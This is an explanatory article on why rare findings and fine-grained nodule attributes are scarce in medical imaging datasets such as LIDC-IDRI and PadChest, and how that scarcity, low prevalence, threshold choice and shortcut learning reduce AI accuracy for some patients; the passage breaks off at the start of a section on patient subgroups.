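# Rare findings in small medical imaging datasets: how underrepresentation lowers AI accuracy and which patients bear the cost

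## What are rare and fine-grained attributes, and how does an imaging model learn them?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical imaging learn to recognise abnormalities on X-rays, computed tomography (CT) scans and other images. They learn from a collection of past images, each labelled with what it shows. Some abnormalities appear in the collection thousands of times and others only a handful of times. The numbers are also uneven within a single type of abnormality. A collection with many lung nodules may have very few that are faint or hazy. Lung nodules are a good first example because radiologists describe them in so much detail.

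### What a radiologist records about one nodule

A pulmonary nodule is a roughly round spot in the lung, no more than 3 cm across. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a clinical review for primary care doctors, about a quarter of chest CT scans show one, and only about 5% of nodules are cancer. So whoever finds one has to judge how worrying it looks.

On a single scan, size matters most for judging whether a lung nodule is malignant. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review in which at most 1% of nodules under 5 mm were malignant, compared with 6–28% of those between 5 and 10 mm and 64–82% of those over 2 cm. Masci and colleagues consider growth between two scans even more important. A solid cancer typically doubles in volume within 20 to 400 days. Faster growth suggests inflammation, and slower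 growth suggests a benign lesion, although some cancers that appear as hazy nodules take longer than 400 days to double.

Texture describes how dense the nodule looks. A solid nodule hides the lung tissue behind it, a ground-glass nodule is a haze that leaves the tissue visible, and a part-solid nodule has both hazy and solid parts. Part-solid nodules carry the highest risk of cancer and pure ground-glass nodules the lowest.

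Spiculation, a fringe of small spikes around a nodule's edge, raises the relative risk of cancer more than fivefold according to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, and a smooth margin lowers it about fivefold. Calcium that fills the nodule, sits at its centre, forms layers or looks like popcorn points to a benign lesion, while off-centre or speckled calcium raises concern. Visible fat nearly always means a hamartoma, a benign growth.

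Location also matters, since nodules in the upper lobes are about twice as likely to be malignant. The last attribute, subtlety, is how hard the nodule is to see, and it matters more for finding a nodule than for judging it. Goyal, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Diffusion-Driven Fine-Grained Nodule Synthesis Framework for Enhanced Lung Nodule Detection* that a nodule on an X-ray may be faint or lie behind a rib or a vessel. In one Japanese X-ray collection, nodules are graded into five levels of difficulty by how well 20 radiologists did on them, according to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance*.

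How strongly these signs appear to predict cancer depends on which nodules a study includes. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence and risk factors for malignancy*, pooled 54 studies and found that a lobulated (scalloped) outline nearly quadrupled the odds of cancer, whereas *Navigating pulmonary nodules* gives a rise of about 10%. But 57% of the nodules in the pooled studies were malignant, and most of the studies confirmed the diagnosis from tissue, so they probably over-represent nodules that already looked suspicious enough to sample. *Relationship between size and other radiological features with malignancy in pulmonary nodules* found no significant effect of location in its patient series, but cancer was so common there (74% of upper-lobe nodules and 70% of the rest) that a difference had little room to show. A model trained on nodules biopsied in hospital may therefore associate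 the same attribute with a different cancer risk than one trained on screening scans.

A nodule's attributes determine the patient's follow-up. The American College of Radiology's *Lung RADS 2022* (2022) sorts American lung-screening results into categories. Under this scheme, a solid 10 mm nodule on a first screening scan falls into category 4A, and the patient returns for another CT in three months. A pure ground-glass nodule of the same size falls into category 2, and one with popcorn calcification falls into category 1. In both cases, the next scan is a year away. Spikes on the solid nodule can move it up to 4X, where the estimated chance of cancer exceeds 15%. A program that detects the nodule and measures it correctly but gets the texture wrong could therefore lead to the wrong follow-up.

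Research collections record attributes in different ways. In *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung-screening dataset from Québec, readers answer yes or no for spiculation, fat, benign calcification and several other properties of each solid nodule, and every answer defaults to "no". The American collection LIDC-IDRI uses graded scales. Up to four radiologists rated each nodule on eight attributes, which *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) lists as subtlety, internal structure, calcification, sphericity, margin, lobulation, spiculation and texture. Texture runs from 1 for ground glass to 5 for solid. Calcification has six grades, five for different patterns and one for none. Researchers often simplify these scales before training. For example, *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) merges all five calcification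 patterns into a single "present" label, which erases the difference between a reassuring pattern and a worrying one.

### Findings, attributes, subgroups and cells

A finding is an abnormality or object that a reader reports on a scan, such as a nodule, a fracture or a chest drain. An attribute is a finer property of a finding, namely its location, appearance (texture, border, calcification) or severity. In "spiculated nodule", the nodule is the finding and "spiculated" is an attribute.

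A subgroup is a set of patients or images that share a characteristic, such as sex, age band, recorded race, scanner or an attribute of the finding. A cell is the combination of a finding or attribute with a subgroup, such as rib fracture in women over 80. The positive count is the number of cases in a dataset or cell that truly have the finding.

Splitting a dataset by both nodule attributes and patient characteristics quickly leaves few cases in each group. *Volumetric lung nodule segmentation using adaptive ROI with multi-view residual learning* breaks down a test set of 492 LIDC-IDRI nodules by attribute score, and only 11 have the lowest texture score, the one for pure ground glass. Comparing men and women in three age bands would divide those 11 nodules among six groups.

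### From image to score

Most imaging models learn by supervised training, that is, from examples with known answers. Each image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and is paired with a label, usually a list of ones and zeros that marks which findings are present. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest on chest X-rays in which each of 142,928 training images has a list of 30 such entries. These labels are report-derived, meaning that software extracted them from the radiologist's written report and nobody looked at the image again. A patient whose list is all zeros may still have an abnormality outside the 30 categories.

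The model is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an image's pixel values into a score between 0 and 1 for each finding. A loss function, usually cross-entropy for yes/no labels, measures how far each score is from its label. If p is the score, the loss is −log(p) when the finding is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. For a true nodule, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

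The training program then updates the weights. For each weight, it computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with each batch of images, usually for several passes through the whole collection.

This procedure refers to an attribute only if someone has labelled it. If the only label is "nodule", a spiculated nodule and a smooth one both count as 1, so the loss does not reward the model for telling them apart. The model may still pick up on spikes where they help to separate nodules from blood vessels. A developer who wants the model to report spiculation has to add it to the label list and find someone to label the images for it. *Minimum Data, Maximum Impact* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025) notes that radiologists do not routinely record such attributes in their reports. This is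 one reason why large collections with attribute labels are scarce.

### From score to call

To turn a model's score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The choice can matter as much as the model. In the chest X-ray contest, the winning entry ranked the images best but caught only 30% of true cases at its fixed threshold, averaged over the 30 findings, while an entry that ranked them less well caught 51%.

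Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 scans, of which 10 show the finding. The model flags 8 of those 10 and 50 scans without the finding.

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, is (8 + 940) / 1,000, or about 95%, even though 50 of the 58 alarms are false. A program that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99%, but would miss every patient with the finding.

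Other measures separate the two kinds of error. Sensitivity, often called recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%, so the two always add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of finding-free scans that the model flags, 50 of 990, or about 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 8 of 58, or about 14%, and it matters far more than the false positive rate to a radiologist who has to check every flag.

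All of these figures change when the threshold moves. Two common measures don't need a threshold because they depend only on how the scores rank the scans. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. Average precision (AP) is the average of the precision values calculated at each true case, going down the list from the highest score. Random guessing gives an AP roughly equal to the share of positives, here 0.01. The mean AP over all findings is called mAP.

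Suppose the ten true cases in the example rank 3, 8, 15, 22, 30, 38, 47, 56, 150 and 400. There are 9,900 ways to pair a true case with a finding-free scan, and the true case scores higher in 9,186 of them, so the AUROC is 0.93. The precision is 1/3 at the first true case, 2/8 at the second and only 10/400 at the last, and the average over all ten, the AP, is 0.17. The two numbers differ because AUROC compares the false alarms with all 990 negatives, while AP compares them with the few true cases found so far. Lin, Holste and colleagues (2025), in *CXR-LT 2024*, ranked the entries to an earlier round of the contest by mAP because AUROC can look inflated when positives are few.

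AUROC can also measure how much the finer attributes add to size when predicting cancer. Tushar and colleagues took two large CT models that others had trained and fitted simple add-ons that estimate the eight LIDC-IDRI attributes from the models' output. They then predicted cancer from those estimates together with nodule size. On 2,487 nodules from Duke University, the two versions reached AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.73, while size alone reached 0.73. However, the add-ons estimated the attributes poorly. They reproduced at most 24% of the variation in the radiologists' subtlety ratings, and almost none for calcification. The experiment therefore shows that a model's weak estimates of attributes add little to size, but it did not test how much accurate estimates would add.

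### The long tail

In a collection of images, a few findings typically account for most of the examples, while many others have only a few examples each. This pattern is called a long tail, or long-tailed distribution. The common findings are the head classes and the rare ones are the tail classes. Dong and colleagues call a finding common if it appears in more than 10% of images, rare if it appears in 0.1% to 1%, and very rare if it appears in less than 0.1%. In their training set, 0.1% is about 143 images.

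Besides the rare findings that are labelled, there are others with no labels at all. Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings, but their benchmark includes only 45.

The imbalance ratio, the usual measure of unevenness, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026) gives a ratio of about 54 for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images in eight classes, and 256 for ImageNet-LT, a set of everyday photographs that researchers deliberately made uneven. Attributes within one finding can be similarly imbalanced. Among the 492 test nodules from LIDC-IDRI, 330 have the highest texture score and 11 have the lowest, a ratio of 30. For internal structure, the largest group has 487 nodules and the smallest has 2, a ratio of about 244. This ratio is unstable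 because the smallest group is so small that one more nodule in it would lower the ratio to about 162.

For patients, the questions are how many findings a model misses and how many false alarms it raises because its training set had too few relevant examples, and which patients those errors affect. If the loss of accuracy is large, the next question is whether better training, larger models, synthetic images or rules for clinical use can recover it.

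## Why are clinically important attributes so scarce in labelled scan collections?

Some attributes are scarce because few patients have them. Others are common in hospitals but never become labels, because the label list has no entry for them or the radiologist did not mention them in the report. Collecting more scans helps only with the first kind of scarcity.

### Few patients, divided many ways

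*PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) is a Spanish collection of 109,931 chest X-ray examinations from one hospital, labelled for 174 findings, 19 diagnoses and 104 locations in the body. The number of examinations per label falls quickly after the most common labels.

| Label in PadChest | Examinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 10,527 | 9.6% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 8,593 | 7.8% |
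| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 440 | 0.40% |
| Pneumoperitoneum (free air in the abdomen) | 56 | 0.05% |
| Pneumomediastinum (air in the centre of the chest) | 18 | 0.02% |
| Dextrocardia (heart on the right side) | 14 | 0.01% |
| Empyema (pus around the lung) | 4 | 0.004% |
| Haemothorax (blood around the lung) | 0 | 0% |

Pneumothorax and free air in the abdomen can both need urgent treatment, yet together they account for fewer than 500 examinations. The figures for empyema and haemothorax probably understate how many patients had them. Pus, blood and ordinary fluid look much the same on an X-ray, so a radiologist who has only the image will tend to write "pleural effusion".

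How often a finding appears also depends on whom a hospital scans. *Two-Phase Occupational Screening in Coal-Fired Power Plant Workers* reports that 3.7% of the nodules found in 186 workers screened by CT were ground-glass and 0.6% were part-solid. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* reports 7.3% ground-glass and 12.6% part-solid among 1,110 nodules from LIDC-IDRI. LIDC-IDRI mixes screening scans with diagnostic ones, which may explain part of the difference. At the workers' rate, a collection of 1,000 nodules would include about six part-solid ones, the type most likely to be cancer.

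Each additional property divides the cases into smaller groups. If 5% of 1,000 annotated nodules have an attribute, there are 50 cases. If a tenth of those are in one particular part of the lung, 5 remain, and splitting them by sex leaves 2 or 3 in each group. These are averages, and about one collection in twelve would have no cases in a given sex, since each nodule has a 0.25% chance of belonging to that group and 0.9975 to the power 1,000 is about 0.08. To get 50 cases in that group, a team would have to annotate about 20,000 nodules. The calculation assumes that attribute, location and sex are independent. If they are linked, some groups will have more cases and others fewer.

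For an attribute with prevalence p, the chance that a collection of n nodules includes no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one nodule in 1,000 has the attribute, a collection of 1,000 nodules has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of including none. A collection needs about 3,000 nodules to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Large collections can also contain very few examples of a finding in a particular patient group. Only 274 of PadChest's 160,868 images follow the hospital's protocol for children up to three years old. At the overall rate of 0.4%, we would expect about one of them to show a pneumothorax.

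### The ratings in LIDC-IDRI

Besides the eight attributes, LIDC-IDRI includes a rating of how likely each nodule is to be malignant. *Semantic characteristic grading of pulmonary nodules based on deep neural networks* (Liu, Zhao and Pang, 2023) tabulates these ratings for 3,091 nodule images from 200 of the dataset's cases.

| Attribute (meaning of the scores) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
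| Texture (1 ground glass, 5 solid) | 149 | 38 | 129 | 267 | 2,508 | – |
| Calcification (1 popcorn, 2 layered, 3 solid, 4 off-centre, 5 central, 6 none) | 0 | 10 | 148 | 18 | 46 | 2,869 |
| Spiculation (1 none, 5 marked) | 1,677 | 528 | 406 | 220 | 260 | – |
| Lobulation (1 none, 5 marked) | 1,401 | 800 | 423 | 365 | 102 | – |
| Internal structure (1 soft tissue, 2 fluid, 3 fat, 4 air) | 3,075 | 1 | 11 | 4 | – | – |
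| Margin (1 poorly defined, 5 sharp) | 135 | 241 | 450 | 937 | 1,328 | – |
| Sphericity (1 elongated, 5 round) | 13 | 218 | 986 | 928 | 946 | – |
| Subtlety (1 hardest to see, 5 obvious) | 129 | 174 | 597 | 672 | 1,519 | – |

About 81% of the images are scored as showing a fully solid nodule, and 93% show no calcification. None shows popcorn calcification, one of the reassuring patterns. The 492 test nodules in *Volumetric lung nodule segmentation using adaptive ROI with multi-view residual learning* also include none with popcorn calcification, and none with layered calcification. The shortage is worse than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues count images rather than nodules. With about 15 images per case, the ten images showing layered calcification could all come from one or two patients.

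Fat is even rarer. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* reports no fatty nodules among 1,385 from LIDC-IDRI, but 13 among 885 from a single-centre collection. At the single-centre rate, the LIDC-IDRI sample would have had about 20. It may have had none partly because of how the researchers combined the readers' scores, since Liu and colleagues, who relied mainly on the first two readers, found 11 images scored as fat.

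Scarcity of this kind can lead researchers to drop an attribute altogether. *Nodule2vec* (2020), a system for retrieving similar nodules, left out the LIDC-IDRI ratings for calcification, texture, spiculation and internal structure because they varied so little from one nodule to the next. It kept the other five, which were subtlety, sphericity, margin, lobulation and malignancy. The omitted ratings include the attributes that most affect a patient's follow-up.

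### Attributes missing from the label list

Some attributes are missing from labelled collections because the rating form leaves them out, even when they are common in patients. LIDC-IDRI has no rating for pleural tags, air bronchograms or cavities. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, 61% of 885 nodules from a single centre had a pleural tag, a strand that joins the nodule to the lining of the lung. An air bronchogram, an air-filled airway visible inside the nodule, appeared in 20%, and a cavity in 5%. Rating more scans on the same form would not add these labels.

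LIDC-IDRI has no attribute ratings for small nodules. According to *Relationship between pulmonary nodule malignancy and surrounding pleurae, airways and vessels* (2021), its readers rated attributes only for nodules of at least 3 mm and marked just the centre of anything smaller. The paper selects only 113 patients with a definite diagnosis, so for most nodules the malignancy rating is a radiologist's opinion.

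Label lists for chest X-rays are coarser. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) explains that MIMIC-CXR, an American collection covering 65,379 patients, takes its labels from the same software as CheXpert, another American collection. The software has 14 labels, one of which is "fracture". PadChest distinguishes 271 examinations with a broken collarbone from 190 with a broken vertebra. In MIMIC-CXR both would carry the same label, and nobody could count them separately without going back to the reports.

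Bustos and colleagues acknowledge that PadChest's labels do not record severity, so a "minimal" effusion and a "severe" one get the same label.

Sometimes a team has detailed labels but merges them into broader ones. For *PadChest-GR*, de Castro, Bustos and colleagues (2024) had radiologists review a subset of PadChest and mark each finding on the image. They judged the original categories too fine for a dataset of 4,555 examinations, so they merged detailed findings into broader parent categories and labelled whatever still made up less than 1% as "Other", which left 24 named categories. This was reasonable, since the 4,000 abnormal examinations they drew at random would be expected to include only about one case of pneumomediastinum. But as a result, the part of PadChest with the most trustworthy labels has the fewest kinds of rare finding.

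### What the report leaves out

Most labels in the large X-ray collections come from radiology reports, so they can include only what the radiologist wrote. Bustos and colleagues warn that radiologists do not consistently mention pacemakers, catheters, old granulomas or mild chronic changes. What they mention depends on the clinical question, the department that ordered the scan and how busy the radiologist is. A zero label may therefore mean that the finding was absent or that the radiologist left it out of the report.

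Follow-up scans also lose information when their reports describe a finding as unchanged without naming it. This happens in 10,140 PadChest examinations, about 9% of the total. Bustos and colleagues recommend copying the finding from the patient's earlier report if there is one and deleting the label otherwise.

Hedged wording causes the opposite error. When a report listed several possible diagnoses, the PadChest physicians labelled all of them, so "pneumonia or pulmonary oedema" became two positive labels even if the patient had only one of them. Bustos and colleagues therefore separate findings, which a radiologist can assert from the image alone, from diagnoses that also require blood tests or symptoms.

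Software that labels scans from their reports adds its own errors to those in the reports. Physicians labelled 27,593 PadChest reports by hand, and a neural network trained on them labelled the other 82,338. Bustos and colleagues tested the network on 500 sentences using the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. The score was 0.94 when pooled over all labels, which lets common ones dominate, but 0.49 when each of the 193 labels counted equally.

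A gap that wide suggests that the network does badly on rare labels, although the test may exaggerate the problem. At about 1.3 labels per sentence, 500 sentences contain fewer than 700 labels, so many of the 193 can appear only once or not at all, and a label without examples may count as zero in the average. Either way, the network had few examples of rare labels to learn from. Of the 14 examinations with dextrocardia, physicians labelled four, and the network labelled the other ten after seeing at most those four.

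Radiologists also do not always confirm a rare finding when they review the images, so a count of candidate images can overstate the number of confirmed cases. For the latest CXR-LT contest on chest X-rays, Dong and colleagues selected 159 images from an American collection that might show one of six findings, such as goitre or osteopenia. Three radiologists reviewed them, and at least two of the three confirmed the finding in only 79, about half. Dong and colleagues do not explain how they chose the candidates, so this result is not an error rate for the collection's labels.

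Language models might read reports better than older software, but there is little evidence on rare findings. De Castro and colleagues used GPT-4 to split each report into single-finding sentences, translate them from Spanish into English and match them to labels. Two radiologists then checked each examination, and a panel of three senior colleagues reviewed the 989 on which they disagreed. After these checks, 3,099 of the 4,000 abnormal examinations remained.

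Those losses do not measure GPT-4's accuracy, because the radiologists also rejected examinations for poor images, faulty reports or the need for a side view. The task was also easy for abnormal findings, because the researchers gave GPT-4 PadChest's existing labels, which physicians had assigned by hand, and asked it to write a sentence for each one. The experiment therefore supports using a language model to tidy and translate known findings, but does not show how often it would miss a rare one in an unlabelled report. A direct test would hide the physicians' labels and count how many the model recovers, though it would have only four reports for dextrocardia.

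### Expert time and expert disagreement

The alternative to using reports is to have radiologists label the images themselves. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, four radiologists read each of the 1,018 scans in LIDC-IDRI independently, then reread it with the other three readers' marks visible. That adds up to more than 8,000 readings, yet some attributes still have no examples in the collection.

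Drawing the outlines takes little of the time needed to label a scan collection. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* reports that a senior radiologist needed 14.5 seconds to trace one nodule in three cross-sections. At that speed, tracing the 1,019 nodules in its two test collections would take about four hours. Preparing the reference outlines for those collections took a radiologist nearly three years. That job also included locating each nodule and outlining it in three dimensions, but the paper also cites radiologists' limited availability and heavy clinical workload.

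In the same study, three people without medical training took a short course and learned to outline nodules with the help of a segmentation model. They failed most often on ground-glass nodules, which the senior radiologist and a medical student outlined accurately. A project that hires non-experts to save money can therefore expect its worst labels on a type of nodule it already has few examples of.

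Experts also disagree on how to rate these attributes. Liu and colleagues list the scores that four radiologists gave to several LIDC-IDRI nodules. For one nodule, three readers scored spiculation at 2 and the fourth scored it at 5. For another, three saw solid calcification and one saw none. These few examples don't show how often readers disagree, but *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics and 3D CNNs* (2020) reports a wider problem, with inconsistent spiculation and lobulation ratings in about 100 of the first 399 cases.

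Researchers often deal with disagreement between readers by discarding cases. *Nodule2vec* used only nodules that at least three of the four readers had accepted, which left 1,186. Such strict rules probably remove faint nodules more often than obvious ones, because readers are more likely to miss faint nodules.

Location is just as hard to agree on. For most findings in PadChest-GR, two radiologists independently drew boxes around the abnormality. The median overlap between their boxes, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered, was 0.53. De Castro and colleagues used a set of rules to choose the better version, and chose at random for the 436 findings where the rules failed.

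Money and scans only partly relieve the scarcity. The Indian company Qure.ai has a private collection of 1.2 million chest X-rays from partner hospitals, which Goyal and colleagues used to build an image generator. About 40,000 of the X-rays show nodules. Three radiologists labelled nodule properties, producing 7,875 labels for calcification, 5,153 for an irregular border and 5,000 grades for subtlety. The public Japanese set on which the company tested its work has only 154 nodules. Dividing the irregular-border nodules by location and sex, as in the earlier example, would leave about 260 per group instead of 2 or 3. But the company still has border labels for only about 39% of its nodule X-rays and subtlety grades for about 12%.

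### Whose scans they are and who may use them

A collection also reflects the patients of the hospitals that contribute to it. The seven American academic centres that supplied LIDC-IDRI's scans, listed in *Automatic Categorization and Scoring of Solid, Part-Solid and Non-Solid Pulmonary Nodules*, include two large cancer hospitals. In *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, 24.5% of the LIDC-IDRI training nodules are spiculated, compared with 71.6% in the single-centre collection, where the median nodule is also twice as large (20 mm against 10 mm). How common spiculation is therefore depends on the archive, and neither figure describes patients in general.

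Dack and Dai compare the four largest public chest X-ray collections. Three come from the United States and one, PadChest, comes from Spain. They also cite an estimate that more than half of the clinical datasets used for medical AI come from the United States or China. PadChest includes few children, and PadChest-GR includes none because de Castro and colleagues excluded everyone aged 18 or under. The remaining patients have a median age of 69.

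Pooling collections can bring together more rare cases, but a model may be able to tell the collections apart. Dack and Dai cropped X-rays from all four collections to the lungs, covered the corners where hospitals place markers, and trained a network to identify which collection each image came from. It achieved an F1 score of 99%. If most examples of a rare finding come from one hospital, a model could learn to recognise the hospital instead of the finding.

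Breast imaging has a similar shortage, and most of its images are hard to obtain. *MammoExpert* (Dai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier mammography collections with about 4.2 million images in total. About 96% of those images are in two collections. New York University has not released one, and researchers must apply to a committee for access to the other, a British collection. Dai and colleagues also note that rare tumour subtypes seldom appear in open datasets.

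One dataset was built to fill the gap by searching Google Images, the PubMed database and other open sources for each subtype in the World Health Organization's classification. It contains 2,379 of the 4,382 candidate images and covers 67 subtypes. Fifteen of those have 20 samples or fewer, including secretory carcinoma with 18, mucoepidermoid carcinoma with 8 and papillary adenoma with 5. Images published in journals are probably clearer or more unusual than average, so even these few may not be typical. The mix of diagnoses also differs from that in a screening clinic, since about two-thirds of the images show cancer.

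Access to a collection can also narrow after researchers have come to depend on it. The 2024 CXR-LT contest used 377,110 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For 2026, Dong and colleagues switched to PadChest, citing "recent access restrictions on MIMIC-CXR". They do not describe the restrictions or say who lost access. The training set shrank to 142,928 images. Only 20 of the 30 findings in the main task carry over from the previous edition, and the organisers chose the other ten because they are common.

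## How does scarcity turn into errors, and when does it not?

A model can miss a rare finding because its threshold is too high, even though it scores the true cases above the other scans. Lowering the threshold recovers these cases. A model can also miss the finding because it had too few examples to learn what the finding looks like. The true cases are then scattered through the ranking, and lowering the threshold does little for those that rank below thousands of healthy scans.

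### A low prevalence lowers every score

Suppose a model can't distinguish between some training images, so it gives them all the same score p. If a share q of them have the finding, their average cross-entropy loss is −q log(p) − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Training therefore moves the score towards q, and the score becomes an estimate of the probability of the finding among similar images in the training collection.

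Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts. If D means that the finding is present and x is the image, then

P(D | x) / P(not D | x) = [P(x | D) / P(x | not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The left side gives the odds of the finding once the model has the image. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the image is in patients with the finding than in patients without it. The second factor, the prior odds, depends only on how common the finding is. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

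log-odds of the finding = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

A rarer finding has lower prior odds, which lowers every image's score by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The table applies the formula to an image that is 50 times as likely in patients with the finding as in patients without it.

| Prevalence in training | Log prior odds | Log likelihood ratio | Log-odds | Probability | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 0.5 |
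|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 3.9 | −3.0 | 0.05 | 999 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 | 0.34 | 99 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.93 | 4 |

A threshold of 0.5 misses this image at 1% prevalence but easily catches it at 20%, although the evidence in the image is identical. Lowering the threshold to about 0.04 at 1% prevalence catches the image, because that threshold flags images with a likelihood ratio of at least 4, just as 0.5 does at 20%.

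A score of 0.34 is not a mistake in itself, because at 1% prevalence about 34 of every 100 images with that score come from patients who have the finding. A threshold of 0.5 gives the fewest total errors, but it does the least harm only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

A developer can use the same formula to adapt a model to a hospital where the finding is more or less common, by adding the difference between the two log prior odds to every output. This works as long as the disease produces the same kinds of images in both places. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of this correction on 30 medical image tasks, with test sets whose largest class was up to ten times the size of the smallest.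 As the classes became more uneven, the uncorrected scores drifted further from the true probabilities, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. Correcting the scores for the new prevalence lowered the average penalty for errors by 25%. AUROC hardly changed, since it does not depend on prevalence.

Godau and colleagues found that only one of 53 published works using the same datasets mentioned recalibrating the scores. However, their test conditions were favourable. They created the shift by resampling images from the same collection, which kept the likelihoods the same, whereas a new hospital may also have different scanners and sicker patients. A ratio of ten is also mild compared with the ratio for findings that appear in 0.1% of images.

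Prevalence can differ within one hospital too. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that 35% of its MIMIC-CXR X-rays from portable machines showed a pleural effusion, compared with 11% of those from fixed machines. Suppose a model can tell the two kinds of X-ray apart, and an image is five times as likely with an effusion as without one. The model would give that image a probability of 0.73 in the portable group and 0.38 in the fixed group, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch an effusion in the portable group but miss it in the fixed group.

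In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found group differences of this general kind. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers, each with a single threshold for all patients, and compared racial groups within two American hospitals. None of the classifiers showed a statistically significant race difference in AUROC at either hospital, but the false positive rate differed significantly in 107 of them at one hospital and in 54 at the other. The groups were too small to rule out a difference in ranking, since the AUROC gap at the first hospital had to exceed about 0.08 in a typical model to be significant. The study did not identify why the scores differed, and prevalence is only one possible reason.

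### Too few examples to learn from

The training loss is an average over all images, so a rare finding contributes very little to it. If a finding appears in 0.1% of images, a model that has learned nothing about it and scores every image 0.001 has an average loss of only 0.008 for that finding. If a finding appears in 20% of images, a model that has learned nothing about it and scores every image 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50, about 63 times as much. A model trained on 30 findings at once therefore reduces its loss far more by improving on the common ones.

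Rare positives also appear in few training steps. At a prevalence of 0.1%, about 97% of batches of 32 images contain no positive case, and each of those batches pushes down the scores for that finding. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites work by Francazi and colleagues, who found that the common class dominates the early updates and that performance on the rare class drops at first.

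Scarcity and low prevalence are separate causes of error, but they usually occur together. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) trained decision trees on 26 datasets, and the rarer class had the higher error rate in every one. The paper attributes this partly to algorithms that maximise accuracy, which favour the common class, and partly to having few rare examples, which leaves parts of the rare class unsampled.

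A model with millions of weights can also memorise ten positive images. It can fit the curve of one patient's spine or a marker on another patient's film, bringing its training loss close to zero without learning anything that applies to new patients.

With few positive cases, a model can learn features that match the finding only by chance. Suppose the images have 1,000 incidental features unrelated to the finding, each present independently in half of all images. With five positive cases, about 31 of those features will appear in all five by chance (1,000 divided by 2⁵). A model that labels an image positive only when ten specific features from those 31 are present would rule out all but about one in 1,000 of the healthy training images, yet it would be no better than guessing on new patients. With 20 positive cases, the expected number of features shared by all of them falls to about 0.001.

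A shortcut is a misleading feature that accompanies a finding in the training data but is not part of it. Some shortcuts are linked to the finding by more than chance. For example, doctors insert chest drains to treat pneumothorax, and *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that pneumothorax models rely on these drains.

A patient's sex can also act as a shortcut. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models* examined calf images from photoacoustic imaging, in which pulses of light make tissue emit ultrasound. One model predicted the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.75, and another diagnosed narrowed leg arteries with an AUROC of 0.79. The dataset was so small that the confidence interval for sex ran from 0.52 to 0.94, but a sex classifier trained on it also worked on healthy volunteers, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the calf. If most of the diseased patients in such a dataset are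 men, a model can lower its loss by treating male sex as a sign of disease. It will then tend to miss the disease in women and raise false alarms in men.

The number of positive examples can overstate how much a model has to learn from. According to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (2022), a rare class often consists of several small clusters. Free air in the abdomen, for example, can appear on an X-ray as a wide crescent or a thin line under the diaphragm, so the 56 PadChest examinations with this finding may include only a few with the thin line, which is harder to detect.

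All of these problems make the model worse at ranking scans with the finding above scans without it. Suppose 10 of 10,000 scans show a finding. If a model ranks all ten in the top 50 but scores them below 0.5, a lower threshold catches all ten with at most 40 false alarms. If it ranks five of the ten below 5,000 healthy scans, any threshold low enough to catch all five also causes at least 5,000 false alarms. Lower thresholds and loss functions that give rare cases more weight change how much the existing examples count, but they do not add new ones.

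### Does a patient group need its own examples?

A model trained on a collection with few women will work less well for women only if it cannot learn what it needs from the men's images.

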